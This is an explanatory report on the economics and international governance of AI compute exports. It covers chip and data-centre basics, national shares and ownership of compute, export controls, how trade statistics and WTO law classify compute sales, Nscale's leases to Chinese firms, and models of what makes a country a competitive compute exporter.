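# Compute exports and the international rules being made for them

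## Computing power and why governments regulate it

Computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence needs. AI companies use it to make a model and then to run the finished model for users. The machines that supply it are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of manufacturers, so a few countries have most of the world's compute. This imbalance has led to international trade. In a compute export, a data centre in one country does computational work for a customer in another, who sends data and receives results over a network. In a chip export, the hardware itself is sent abroad. Governments take an interest in both because whoever decides where the chips go and who may use them has some say over who can build advanced AI.

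### From the chip to the data centre

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google and Amazon also have their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000.

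A server is a computer that contains several of these chips along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Operators stack servers in racks, tall cabinets that keep the chips close enough to exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air is poor at removing that much heat, so builders pipe liquid coolant over the chips.

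*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system. A data centre is the place that houses the machines. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings, generally less than 10 kilometres apart, as one AI data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator. The operator is the company that runs the site or sells cloud services from it, and it might neither own nor use the chips.

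### Training, inference and renting

A model learns through training, in which software processes enormous collections of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training uses more compute than any other part of making a model. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it happens each time somebody asks the model a question. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model produces answers all day. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A restriction on training alone would not have applied to about half of the company's compute.

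A customer can buy chips and build a data center to house them, or rent capacity from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and pay for what it uses. According to *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 World Bank report on digital development, renting spares the customer the initial outlay and lets it expand at short notice, but becomes expensive at very large scale over long periods and can tie the customer to one supplier. The chapter names OpenAI among the companies that buy their chips outright, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Companies that own computing capacity also rent it. Google, one of the largest cloud providers, leases capacity from SpaceX, as does Anthropic.

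### From megawatts to operations

People describe the size of a data centre in chips, megawatts of electricity or operations per second. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed.

Take an imaginary site with 100 megawatts for its computing equipment, filled with chips that draw 1,000 watts each. The rest of the server and the network add about 74% to that, by the factor in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so each chip needs 1,740 watts:

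100,000,000 W ÷ 1,740 W ≈ 57,000 chips

Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about twice the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵. The whole site then has a peak speed of

57,000 × 4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second

or about 115,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The imaginary site would need about 25 days for that at peak speed, and longer in practice, because chips at work fall short of their data sheets. Cooling and other overheads would raise the site's total demand for electricity to between 120 and 140 megawatts.

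Sites vary around this ratio. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts of computing equipment and 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about 118,000 per 100 megawatts. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has more power, at 1,037 megawatts, but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, a third fewer per megawatt. Which of the world's known data centres is largest therefore depends on whether size is measured in megawatts or H100-equivalents.

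### Four properties that make compute governable

Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Sastry and colleagues used this contrast to argue for governing AI through its hardware. Their paper introduced what is now the standard list of compute's relevant properties: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They argued that these properties would let a government see who is developing advanced AI, steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and enforce its rules. They also warned of threats to privacy and of concentrated power, and disagreed among themselves about which measures would be desirable. Nearly three years later, some of the four properties have held up better than others.

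Advanced AI takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of power, so big sites are still hard to hide. Epoch AI's analysts recognise them in satellite images by their outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, and then estimate each site's power from its cooling equipment. Where they had another figure for comparison, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Yet on 3 December 2026 their database covered only about 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%), partly because they began with large sites and mostly with American ones. Another part of the gap is harder to close, because many sites under 100 megawatts attract little notice, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans although they can house tens of thousands of chips. Satellite images also cannot show who is renting the machines.

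Excludability has weakened most. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. But by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its median figure, 660,000, would make up about a third of the country's compute. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats this discrepancy as consistent with smuggling. A company barred from buying a chip can also sometimes rent one abroad. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US export controls then generally permitted Chinese customers to do so, subject to end-use restrictions and screening against sanctions lists. Unlike a smuggled chip, a rented one stays with a provider who can cut the customer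 off.

Compute can be measured in operations per second, which chip data sheets list, but the figure depends on the number format. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8 or even 4 bits, so a count of operations means little unless the format is also given. For inference, the count also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which can hold a fast processor back. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis by Li for Epoch AI, used an index that takes these into account. It found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A government that counted only operations would have missed much of that growth.

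The supply chain is still very concentrated. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designs them, mostly at its plants in Taiwan. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has more competition than before. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but TSMC fabricates those chips too.

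Huawei is the exception, having developed its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain after US controls restricted its access to TSMC. It accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, but its output of compute is smaller than that share suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if the company cannot obtain foreign memory. Sastry and colleagues had listed this kind of decoupling among the risks of their approach, since controls give a country good reason to build its own supply chain.

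### Where the compute is and who owns it

There is no official worldwide register of AI chips, so every national share is an estimate. The most recent estimates come from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

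The American share is rising, and reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips, by number, at about 18%. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute, its average chip has little more than half the power of the world's average chip.

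Other measures give quite different national shares. The World Bank chapter covers co-location data centres, which house equipment for many customers and are used for far more than AI. In June 2025 the United States had 26% of these sites but nearly 40% of their capacity in megawatts. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up the capacity of known AI clusters. Its figures for July 2025 work out at 69% for the United States, 18% for China, 4% for the European Union and 10% for everyone else. These figures cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and the Chinese figure is a lower bound. They also draw on Epoch AI's data, so they are not an independent check on Epoch AI's estimates.

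| Measure | Period | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by where the chips ended up | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Newly acquired AI compute | First half of 2026 | 78% | no figure | 何 |
| AI chips, by number | Published October 2026 | no figure | about 18% | 何 |
| Capacity of known AI clusters | July 2025 | 69% | 18% or more | Federal Reserve |
| Co-location data centres, by number | June 2025 | 26% | no figure | World Bank |
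| Co-location data centres, by megawatts | June 2025 | nearly 40% | no figure | World Bank |

Poor countries hardly appear on any measure. Low-income countries had less than 0.1% of co-location capacity in June 2025, on the World Bank's figures.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures count chips by owner, wherever the chips are located. A company may build data centres abroad, which may give its home government some control over them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips, so its count of Chinese ownership is incomplete.

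OpenAI owns almost no compute but probably used more than any other AI developer in December 2025, at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google DeepMind was 1.58 million, and the margins of error overlap widely.

### One state, a few states, all states

A compute regime is a set of rules and procedures that several states use to govern who may have compute and for what. Export controls that the United States imposes under its own law are not a regime in this sense, even though they affect companies worldwide, because the United States can change them alone. It has done so often. It broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year.

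A regime can also be limited to a small group of countries. The United States and several allies all control exports of chipmaking equipment. Because so few countries are home to the major firms, a small group can affect supply to every country outside it, and those countries have had no say in the rules. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* for a coalition of democracies, which they believe have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

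Rules open to all are those that any state may join, including rivals. Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium in an appendix. The uranium trade is subject to every kind of arrangement, including national export laws, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (in which exporting states coordinate their sales) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (to which almost every state belongs). Compute could come to have the same mix. For example, Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips. A single supplier state could require entries from its own exporters, a club could pool its members' records, or a treaty could require every party to report. The choice would affect which chips the registry covered. Huawei's chips come from a supply chain outside American and allied control, so a registry would need China's participation to count them reliably.

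## What a country sells when it exports compute

"Exporting compute" can refer to several different transactions, and one data centre can be involved in more than one. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* treats Stargate UAE, a project of OpenAI and the Emirati company G42, as an American export because an American developer supplies the infrastructure. But G42 also wants to use the site to run models for customers in the region. If it does, the United Arab Emirates will be exporting compute too. A chip registry would record where the hardware is, but not who sells what to whom.

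### Chips, hosting, rentals and answers

A buyer of exported chips pays once, for the hardware. The exporting country earns wages, taxes and profits from designing and making the chips, and the buyer keeps whatever it later earns by running them. Few chips come from a single country. The United States and Taiwan both earn something when Nvidia sells a chip made by TSMC to a customer in, say, Indonesia.

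A country can instead host a data centre for a foreign company. The Australian company Firmus, for example, plans a 360-megawatt campus on the Indonesian island of Batam (Stanciuc, *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia*, 2026). In such an arrangement, the host country imports chips and capital and exports the results of computation. Customers pay the foreign company, which buys electricity, land, construction and labour locally and pays local taxes, while the profit goes to its owners abroad.

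Local purchases make up a small part of the cost of compute. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), a World Bank working paper, Lokshin estimates that hardware accounts for roughly 90% of the cost of a unit of compute. Nearly every host country has to import that hardware. Electricity, buildings and everything else make up the rest.

A tenth can still be a lot of money in a place with enough data centres. The World Bank chapter on compute cites an industry association's estimate that data centres in Virginia provided nearly 15,000 direct jobs, $1.9 billion in pay and benefits, and $600 million in state and local taxes in 2018. Few hosts can expect as much, because Northern Virginia has the world's highest concentration of data centres, and a government that attracts operators with tax exemptions gives up some of the revenue. Local firms can sometimes negotiate a share of the work.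 The British company Nscale builds data centres and rents out the chips in them. At Narvik in Norway, it has formed a joint venture with the regional energy group Nordkraft to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

If the operator is a domestic company, foreign customers pay it directly. The country then keeps the operator's profit and the tax on it, in addition to the wages and power sales that any host gets. It also takes on more risk, because the operator has to buy the chips before customers pay to use them. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that one of Nscale's loans, for $105 million, finances 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway. That is about $46,000 per chip. A domestic operator that borrowed abroad on similar terms would send the purchase price and the interest out of the country,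 and it would lose money if rental prices fell too quickly.

The last option is to sell what a model produces, such as answers or code. The customer pays the developer by subscription or by the amount of text, and gets no access to the chips themselves, so it cannot use the service to train its own model from scratch. The developer pays whoever runs the data centre. If an American developer uses rented chips in Norway to answer a French user's question, Norway exports a little compute to the United States, and the United States exports an answer to France. Most of the margin on the answer goes to the developer's country. Leicht thinks such sales tie a buyer down less than sales of infrastructure do, because a country that has bought a data centre is largely stuck with it.

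### How trade statistics and trade law classify them

A country's balance of payments records transactions between its residents and non-residents. Under the International Monetary Fund's rules, a company is resident where it has its main economic interest. A working subsidiary is normally resident in the country where it operates, whoever owns it. A service counts as an export when a resident sells it to a non-resident, so the machines that provide it could in principle be in a third country.

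The residence rule can make hosting look more lucrative than it is. If a foreign company's local subsidiary sells $100 million of compute to customers abroad and makes a $20 million profit, the host's service exports rise by the full $100 million. The accounts record the profit separately, as the foreign owner's investment income, and the imported chips under goods, so anyone who looks only at service exports will miss both.

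Trade law asks how the service reaches the customer. The World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) distinguishes four modes of supply:

1. Cross-border supply: the service travels from one country to another, and neither party moves.
2. Consumption abroad: the customer goes to the supplier's country, as a tourist does.
3. Commercial presence: the supplier sets up a business in the customer's country.
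4. Presence of natural persons: the supplier sends people.

WTO members make commitments separately for each service sector and each mode of supply. A government may therefore have promised to let its companies buy cloud services from abroad over the network without having promised to let foreign operators build data centres, or the reverse. Remote use of a data centre best fits the mode called cross-border supply, though one could argue that a customer who logs in to a machine abroad is consuming abroad, which is a different mode. WTO members have never agreed a general rule for which mode applies to electronic services.

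| Transaction | Balance of payments | WTO law |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping chips | Goods export of the country whose resident sells them | Rules on goods; GATS does not apply |
| Hosting a foreign company's data centre | The local subsidiary's foreign sales are the host's service exports; its profit is investment income for the owner | Commercial presence of the foreign company in the host country; cross-border supply from there to customers abroad |
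| Renting out compute from a domestic operator | Service export of the operator's country | Cross-border supply |
| Selling model outputs | Service export of the developer's country, which imports compute if the chips are abroad | Cross-border supply |

A sale of computing can count as trade under GATS but not in the balance of payments. When Amazon's German subsidiary rents servers to a German company, both parties are residents of Germany, so the balance of payments records no service export. Under GATS, the same sale is trade because an American company is supplying a service through a commercial presence in Germany. To measure these sales, statisticians have to collect separate figures on the sales of foreign affiliates.

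The World Bank chapter estimates, from companies' annual reports for 2016 to 2021, that the United States makes 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. Over those years China's share rose from 1% to 6% and Germany's fell from 10% to 6%, which left 1% for all other countries together. The 87% is probably the share of foreign sales that went to companies with American headquarters. If exports had been counted by the location of the servers or the residence of the seller, Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore would surely have had more than 1% between them, because they have large data centres that serve foreign customers. The estimate also covers ordinary cloud computing and storage as well as AI, and its data end before the boom that followed ChatGPT. It is good evidence that American companies dominated the cloud market, but it does not measure how much of the world's exported computation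 happens in the United States.

Official trade statistics from the WTO put American exports of cloud computing and data storage at $8.3 billion in 2023, only 4% of the revenue of the three big American cloud providers. According to the World Bank chapter, these figures may greatly understate the trade, partly because sellers bundle cloud services with other products and partly because the statistics may miss dealings between a company's own subsidiaries. Lokshin, citing the World Bank, puts annual cloud exports at over $9 billion. Dividing $8.3 billion by 87% gives $9.5 billion, so this figure may combine the two sources, although one seems to count by headquarters and the other by residence.

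Whatever its origin, the supposed world total of $9 billion is too low for today's market. Oracle has reportedly agreed to provide the Chinese company Tencent with about 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia for $7 billion over five years (Patrizio, 2026, *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*). At $1.4 billion a year, that one contract would equal about 15% of that total.

### Export capacity

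Past sales, even when statisticians record them well, do not tell us how much a country could sell. Its export capacity is the compute it could supply to foreign customers, whether or not it has found any. To estimate it, one takes the compute that the country has installed and can power, subtracts what domestic users need, and then checks whether network links or the law would hold exports below the remainder:

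E = min[ min(C, P) − D, N, L ]

Here C is the number of chips installed, P is the number that the available electricity can run, and D is the number that domestic users need. N is the number whose output the network can deliver to foreign customers, and L is the number that foreigners may legally use. If domestic users need every chip that can run, E is zero.

A shortage of chips or power reduces total compute, and a government that puts domestic users first will take the whole reduction from exports. Network links and legal permission affect only exports. L can depend on both the host's law and the conditions a supplier state attaches to its export licences. N varies with the type of work. Live speech recognition and robot control require a data centre close to the user, as the World Bank chapter points out, whereas a training run can be done far away.

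Suppose the government of an invented country, Veldia, has announced 1,100 megawatts of data centres. *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian trade report from ServerNews, says that Nscale had 25,000 active chips at sites with 55 megawatts at the end of August 2026, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, Veldia's data centres would hold 500,000 chips.

| Veldia | Chips | Megawatts |
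|---|---|---|
| Announced | 500,000 | 1,100 |
| Electricity available now (P) | 150,000 | 330 |
| Chips installed (C) | 90,000 | 198 |
| Domestic use (D) | 30,000 | 66 |
| Network limit on foreign use (N) | 80,000 | 176 |
| Legal limit on foreign use (L) | 40,000 | 88 |

E = min[ min(90,000, 150,000) − 30,000, 80,000, 40,000 ] = min[ 60,000, 80,000, 40,000 ] = 40,000 chips

Veldia can export 88 megawatts' worth of compute, or 8% of what its government announced, because the supplier state limits how much foreigners can use. Another power station would not raise exports, since the country already has more electricity than its chips can use. Another 50,000 chips would not help either, because foreigners could not legally use them. If the supplier state lifted its limit, Veldia could export the work of 60,000 chips, and buying more hardware would raise exports only after that. With the extra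 50,000 chips and no legal limit, the network would limit exports to the work of 80,000 chips.

Nscale had 55 megawatts running in August, or 4% of the 1.37 gigawatts it described as active and contracted at the end of that month, so 8% is not a pessimistic figure. Active contracts made up about $2.6 billion, or 2.5%, of its $103.4 billion in active and contracted business, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). The largest gap is in the financing for Nscale's agreements with Anthropic, which are worth up to $44.6 billion. Nobody had committed that financing as of Nscale's September prospectus, as Rijo reports in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026).

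Chips had also lagged behind sites. When Nscale announced a $2 billion funding round, it had a pipeline of more than 1.3 gigawatts and contracts for the supply of 200,000 Nvidia chips, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. At 2.2 kilowatts each, those chips would use about 440 megawatts, a third of the pipeline. Such gaps can close quickly, so any figure for export capacity needs a date. By mid-November Nscale had 50,000 active chips, twice as many as in August, out of a planned 461,000.

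### Tencent's lease in Indonesia

On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese companies, including one that would give Tencent access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the report, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), is labeled "rumor" because the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The deals are at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Tencent plans to lease the Indonesian capacity, while ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has leases in Iceland and Norway. Nscale has also discussed a lease with Alibaba but has not presented it as final. The $3 billion covers all of these customers, so Tencent's share is smaller.

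If compute export means work done in one country for a customer in another, Indonesia is the exporter. The chips will be there, use Indonesian electricity, and take up part of Indonesia's export capacity. This definition is the most useful one for regulating the chips, because the exporter stays the same when a company moves a contract from one subsidiary to another.

Under the residence rule, which country exports the compute depends on who signs the contract. If an Indonesian subsidiary of Nscale signs with Tencent in China, Indonesia exports the whole service. If Nscale's London company signs, Britain exports compute to China and Indonesia exports only hosting services to Britain, unless statisticians decide that the Indonesian operation is large and lasting enough to count as a resident branch. If both companies sign through Indonesian subsidiaries, the lease is a domestic transaction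 and does not appear as an export. EconoTimes does not name the signatories.

Nscale's business with ByteDance shows how records of a compute sale can hide who is behind the purchase. The customer for the 2,304 chips in Norway was Spring, a company in Singapore that brought in nearly three-quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025. The loan agreement for the chips names Spring but not ByteDance, and Nscale's prospectus mentions neither, as Dina recounts. The Financial Times connected Spring to ByteDance. If a Norwegian subsidiary of Nscale was the seller, trade statistics would record the sale as a service export from Norway to Singapore, with no sign of a link to China.

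Under GATS, the Tencent lease involves two kinds of trade. Between Britain and Indonesia, it involves a British company's commercial presence in Indonesia. Between Indonesia and China, it is cross-border supply, and GATS treats a service supplied this way from Indonesian territory as Indonesian.

Counting by headquarters, which is probably how the 87% was calculated, would make Britain the exporter, because Nscale's parent is an English company. But the business began as a spin-off from Arkon Energy in Australia, and Nvidia is to hold a special class of non-voting shares in it, according to Rijo.

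Under the other meanings of the phrase, the exporters are different countries. If it refers to chips, the countries that designed and made the hardware were the exporters, and the export was complete when the hardware reached Indonesia. If Tencent uses the chips to answer questions from users in Thailand, China will be exporting model outputs, even though data centres in Indonesia produce them.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the site's revenue would pay for imported chips. Tencent's reported price at Oracle works out to $14,000 per chip per year, or about $1.60 an hour. GB300s may cost more to rent than Oracle's chips, but at that price 6,000 of them would bring in $84 million a year. If each costs $46,000, like the B200s in Norway, and lasts five years, the chips cost about $55 million a year. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, the site needs about 13 megawatts, which would cost about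 $8 million a year at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. That leaves about $21 million for the building, staff, interest, tax and Nscale's profit. Indonesia would receive the $8 million for electricity and some part of the $21 million.

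## What decides whether a country can compete

Selling compute looks like a natural business for a country with cheap electricity. AI chips run day and night, and sending their results abroad by cable costs almost nothing. Iceland has long used its cheap power to make aluminium for export, and computation seems easier to ship. The Jakarta Post's *Energy will decide the AI race* (2026) states the popular view in its title.

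Two models from mid-2026 suggest that cheap power matters little. Lokshin models the trade in compute among 85 countries and concludes that low-cost producers fail to export mainly because buyers do not trust them. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, model the finances of a data centre in ten countries and conclude that how quickly it can start running matters most. A government would start with its courts and data laws if it accepted Lokshin's conclusion, and with permits and grid connections if it accepted the Carnegie one.

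### The cost of a GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Lokshin builds its cost from three inputs: electricity, hardware and the construction of the data centre. A standard way to combine them, with the cost of capital shown separately, is

c = [ a(r, T) × K + a(r, S) × B ] ÷ (8,760 × u) + e × p

where

- c is the cost of one GPU-hour in a given country;
- K is the price of the chip with its share of the server and network;
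- B is the cost per chip of the building, cooling and electrical equipment;
- T and S are the years that the hardware and the building last;
- r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require;
- u is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the chip is working;
- e is the power the chip draws, in kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling;
- p is the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity;
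- a(r, N) = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−N) is the share of a purchase price that the owner must earn back each year to recover it over N years with a return of r.

K is about the same everywhere because a few companies sell the same chips to the whole world, but the other costs vary by country. Hot weather raises e, for example, and earthquake risk can raise B, so Lokshin's data include national temperatures and a marker for seismic zones.

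In Veldia, the invented country from earlier, electricity costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but data centre operators pay 18% for capital. In a second invented country, Caldria, electricity costs 10 cents and operators pay 8%. In both countries, a chip with its share of the server costs $35,000, lasts five years, runs continuously and draws 1.4 kilowatts. The building costs $8,750 per chip and lasts 15 years. Hardware is therefore 80% of the initial outlay, the same share that Bank of America estimates for current data centres, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

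If a $35,000 chip is paid off over five years at an 8% cost of capital, its owner has to earn back 25.05% of the price each year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, the hardware costs $1.00 an hour. At 18%, the owner has to earn back 31.98% each year, and the hardware costs $1.28 an hour.

| Cost per GPU-hour | Caldria | Veldia | Veldia with capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $1.00 | $1.28 | $1.00 |
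| Building | $0.12 | $0.20 | $0.12 |
| Electricity | $0.14 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Total | $1.26 | $1.52 | $1.16 |

Veldia pays less than a third as much for electricity as Caldria, yet its compute costs 21% more. Even if its electricity were free, its compute would still cost 17% more. If its operators could borrow on Caldria's terms, they would undercut Caldria by 8%, and they would stay cheaper as long as their cost of capital was below about 11%.

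The $0.28 per GPU-hour for the hardware in Veldia is close to Lokshin's own result for financing. Lokshin finds that a gap of 10 percentage points in financing costs between big cloud companies in rich countries and locally financed operators in developing ones adds about $0.29 per GPU-hour. Lokshin says this is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers, so that difference must be about 7 cents.

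Hardware accounts for somewhat less of the cost in Veldia and Caldria than Lokshin's 90%. Production costs in Lokshin's calibration differ by only 12–20% across countries. That range presumably applies to countries with similar financing terms, because the financing gap alone makes Veldia's compute 31% more expensive.

*Tokens, Watts, and Geography*, a self-published paper, claims the opposite, that electricity dominates the marginal cost of inference. Both claims can be right, because marginal cost is the cost of running a chip its owner already has for one more hour. That hour takes 4 cents of electricity in Veldia and 14 cents in Caldria. If the rent for an ageing chip fell to 10 cents an hour, its owner would switch it off in Caldria and keep it running in Veldia. Cheap power can therefore make a country a good place to run old chips, but an investor deciding where to put new ones also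 has to recover their purchase price.

Countries that cannot freely buy hardware face different costs from those that can. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* found that American data centres were much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, because Chinese operators lost more from worse chips than they gained from cheap electricity. It also found that unrestricted access to Nvidia's H200 chips would make the two countries very close in raw performance.

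### From production cost to delivered price

Lokshin's is a Ricardian model, named after the economist David Ricardo. Countries differ in what it costs them to produce something, and each buyer picks the cheapest source after adding the costs of trade. For compute, the delivered price can be written as

training: c × (1 + s)

inference: c × (1 + t) × (1 + s)

where t is the cost of latency and s is the sovereignty premium, the extra cost that a buyer attaches to compute from a country it does not trust.

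Latency is the delay while data travel between the user and the data centre. Lokshin treats it as an iceberg cost, the economists' term for a trade cost modelled as if part of the cargo melted on the way, so that the seller has to ship 1 + t units for one to arrive. In this model, the lost cargo represents the value a user loses when an answer is slow. Training has no latency cost in the model, since nobody is waiting for a reply. Inference is also becoming less sensitive to latency. Someone who gives an AI agent an hour's work will hardly notice an extra fifth of a second.

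The sovereignty premium covers a buyer's worries that the host country's government might seize the machines, read the data or cut off the service. The buyer might pay for lawyers, insurance and a backup site elsewhere, or accept the offer only at a lower price. If the law in the buyer's country forbids sending the data to the host, the premium is effectively infinite.

Suppose Veldia's operators get capital at 8% and offer compute to a customer in Caldria for $1.16, when compute in Caldria costs $1.26. A sovereignty premium of a little over 8% is enough to keep a training job in Caldria. If latency adds 3% to the cost of inference, a premium of about 5% is enough to keep inference there too. Production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries, so no country can offer much of a discount to customers who distrust it.

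The premium depends on the buyer as well as the seller. A German bank and a Chinese car maker would probably view a data centre in Siberia very differently. bne IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* describes a build-out there with China as its biggest customer, and points out that Irkutsk has much lower latency to Beijing than South-East Asia does. A country may therefore still be able to sell to some buyers even if others rule it out because they distrust it.

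Finally, Lokshin limits how much each country can sell, because otherwise the cheapest producer would serve every customer who trusted it. The limits draw on estimates of installed data-centre capacity and national grid size. Once a cheap country reaches its limit, buyers have to turn to a more expensive one.

Lokshin also corrects for energy subsidies. A government that sells electricity to data centres below cost pays part of their foreign customers' bills and makes its country look like a more efficient producer than it is. After the correction, several developing countries are still among the cheapest producers. But when Lokshin adds the sovereignty premiums, these countries lose nearly all their exports because of distrust between them and buyers in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

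Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in the calibration, but it has only 5 megawatts of installed capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, 5 megawatts would run about 2,300 AI chips, fewer than half the number Tencent plans to lease in Indonesia. Its neighbours also have little capacity. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan together had just over 4,700 racks in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and only 15 of the region's data centres had a widely used certificate of reliability. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which attract the most data-centre investment among developing countries, are in the middle of Lokshin's cost ranking.

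Weijin Research proposed in *Chinese Token Export* in 2024 that power-rich Chinese regions such as Xinjiang and Yunnan could use their green electricity to provide AI services to Central and South-East Asia. It now considers this a long-term plan rather than a trade that already works at scale.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate what a new 100-megawatt data centre would be worth as an investment in each of ten countries. They assume that it is filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips and owned by a large cloud company that pays for it with its own cash. For each country, they estimate the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and the revenue over 12 years. They then add the remaining value of the business at the end of that period and discount future income, since money is worth less the later it arrives. The result for the United States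 is about $10 billion.

The model's main variable is time to power, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure from project approval to the first running chips. A project counts as approved once the builder has all the major permits and a confirmed source of electricity. The losses below are for the American site.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
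| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million |

A year's delay costs more than $500 million, or over 5% of the site's value. The loss is small for a data centre that would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity because most of the revenue is only late. If a project worth V starts a year late and nothing else changes, its value today falls to V ÷ (1 + r), where r is the discount rate. A loss of 5.4% corresponds to a rate of about 6%, which is plausible for a giant company spending its own money. Delay destroys a larger share of a project's value in countries where capital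 is expensive. At Veldia's 18%, the same delay would destroy about 15%.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give reasons beyond discounting for why delays matter. Money already spent on construction earns nothing while the site stands idle, and a borrower has to keep paying interest. Chips usually arrive last, which limits this loss, but companies that commit to deliveries years ahead could end up with chips they have no power to run. A delayed AI developer also falls behind its rivals, because more compute now means better models and more customers later.

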